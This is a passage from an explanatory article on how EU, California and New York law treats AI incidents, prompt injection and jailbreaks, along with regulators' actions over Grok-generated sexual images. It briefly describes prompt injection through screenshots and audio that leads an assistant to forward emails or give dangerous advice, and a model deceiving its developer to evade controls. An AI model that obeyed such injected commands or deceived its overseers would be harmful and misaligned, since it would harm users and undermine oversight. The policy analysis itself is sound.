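Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition applies whether or not someone attacked the system.

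California's definition is narrower. It covers death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of the model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even without injury, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

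The laws also take effect at different times. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's law, which was amended to bring it closer to SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. Few companies, if any, are therefore likely to owe an Article 73 report yet.

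The 2026 amendments also changed where some reports go. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, providers of high-risk systems in this group will report serious incidents to the AI Office, which will pass the information to national authorities.

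Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the bomb photograph and someone dies as a result. If the model falls under Article 55, its provider would probably have to report the death, whether the person who asked was a terrorist or a worried parent. Under SB 53, one death from a homemade bomb would probably not have to be reported, because the law sets a much higher threshold for harm from misuse. Neither law's reporting duty depends on whether an analyst calls the request a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a divided request.

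The assistant that forwards a user's emails after reading a command in a screenshot would probably not trigger a report under any of the rules in the table unless the harm was serious. The EU's data protection law is more relevant because it generally requires companies to notify a regulator of a personal data breach that puts people at risk. Again, the duty is the same whether the command was in text or an image.

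In some exceptional cases, the kind of attack does matter. A serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as the theft of its weights, triggers a report under the EU code even if no one is injured. But the reporting requirement depends on what the attacker did to the model, and the modality of an input would rarely affect it.

Labels can still affect whether a company realises it has something to report. Under Article 73, the provider has to establish a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a hospital's voice assistant gave dangerous advice after several patients' televisions interfered with it, a search for "prompt injection" might find none of the cases. Recording "audio" in each case would make the connection easier to see.

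The EU code handles this better than a category alone would, because it says signatories should include in their reports a root cause analysis that covers the inputs used and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. A careful report would therefore mention the photograph or recording, but in free text. To count attacks through images, the AI Office would have to read the reports, as researchers already do with voluntary databases.

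### What law regulators used over Grok

Regulators opened cases over the sexualised images that people made with Grok without deciding whether anyone had attacked the model.

| Regulator | Law | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's media regulator | Online Safety Act | Did X assess the risk of illegal content and act on it? |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? |
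| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | General Data Protection Regulation | Did X process people's personal data lawfully? |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, among others | Did xAI help create and spread illegal images? |

All four acted in January or February 2026. None needed to show that a user had bypassed a technical restriction. NIST's misuse category requires such a bypass, so it excludes most of the Grok requests.

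These laws also have gaps. Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate images made with the standalone Grok service, because of the way the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. It could therefore investigate a picture made on X but not the same picture made in Grok's app. A better security taxonomy wouldn't have closed this gap, which comes from the kind of service the Act covers.

EU lawmakers responded to this kind of image with a specific ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual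 turnover, whichever is higher.

A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second test covers a tool that has no restrictions for users to bypass, and it makes the company that released it responsible.

The ban on use applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A man who makes an intimate image of a colleague for his own purposes may therefore not violate the ban, though he could break criminal law. The provider would still be accountable for a system that made the image easy to produce.

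Many of the Grok pictures would nevertheless fall outside the new ban. The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) doesn't cover partial nudity if the image reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexually explicit activity. It would therefore usually allow an ordinary bikini picture, even if the woman in it had never agreed. Lawmakers kept the rule narrow partly to protect freedom of expression and harmless uses such as virtual fitting rooms. But the ban wouldn't cover every one of the 3 million images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, because that estimate included underwear and swimwear.

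The Grok cases show that regulators can forbid or investigate a harm without a security category for it. Lawmakers can name the harm and the company responsible.

Security categories become useful when a provider has to prove that its safeguards are adequate. The European Union expects safeguards to match the state of the art and to account for foreseeable misuse, including ways to get around the safeguards without significant technical modification. Its examples include refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and systems that detect abuse. To judge whether these work, an assessor has to know which inputs the provider tested. Tests that used only typed descriptions of imaginary people would provide little evidence about Grok's image editor, where users supplied a real person's photograph and a short instruction to change it.
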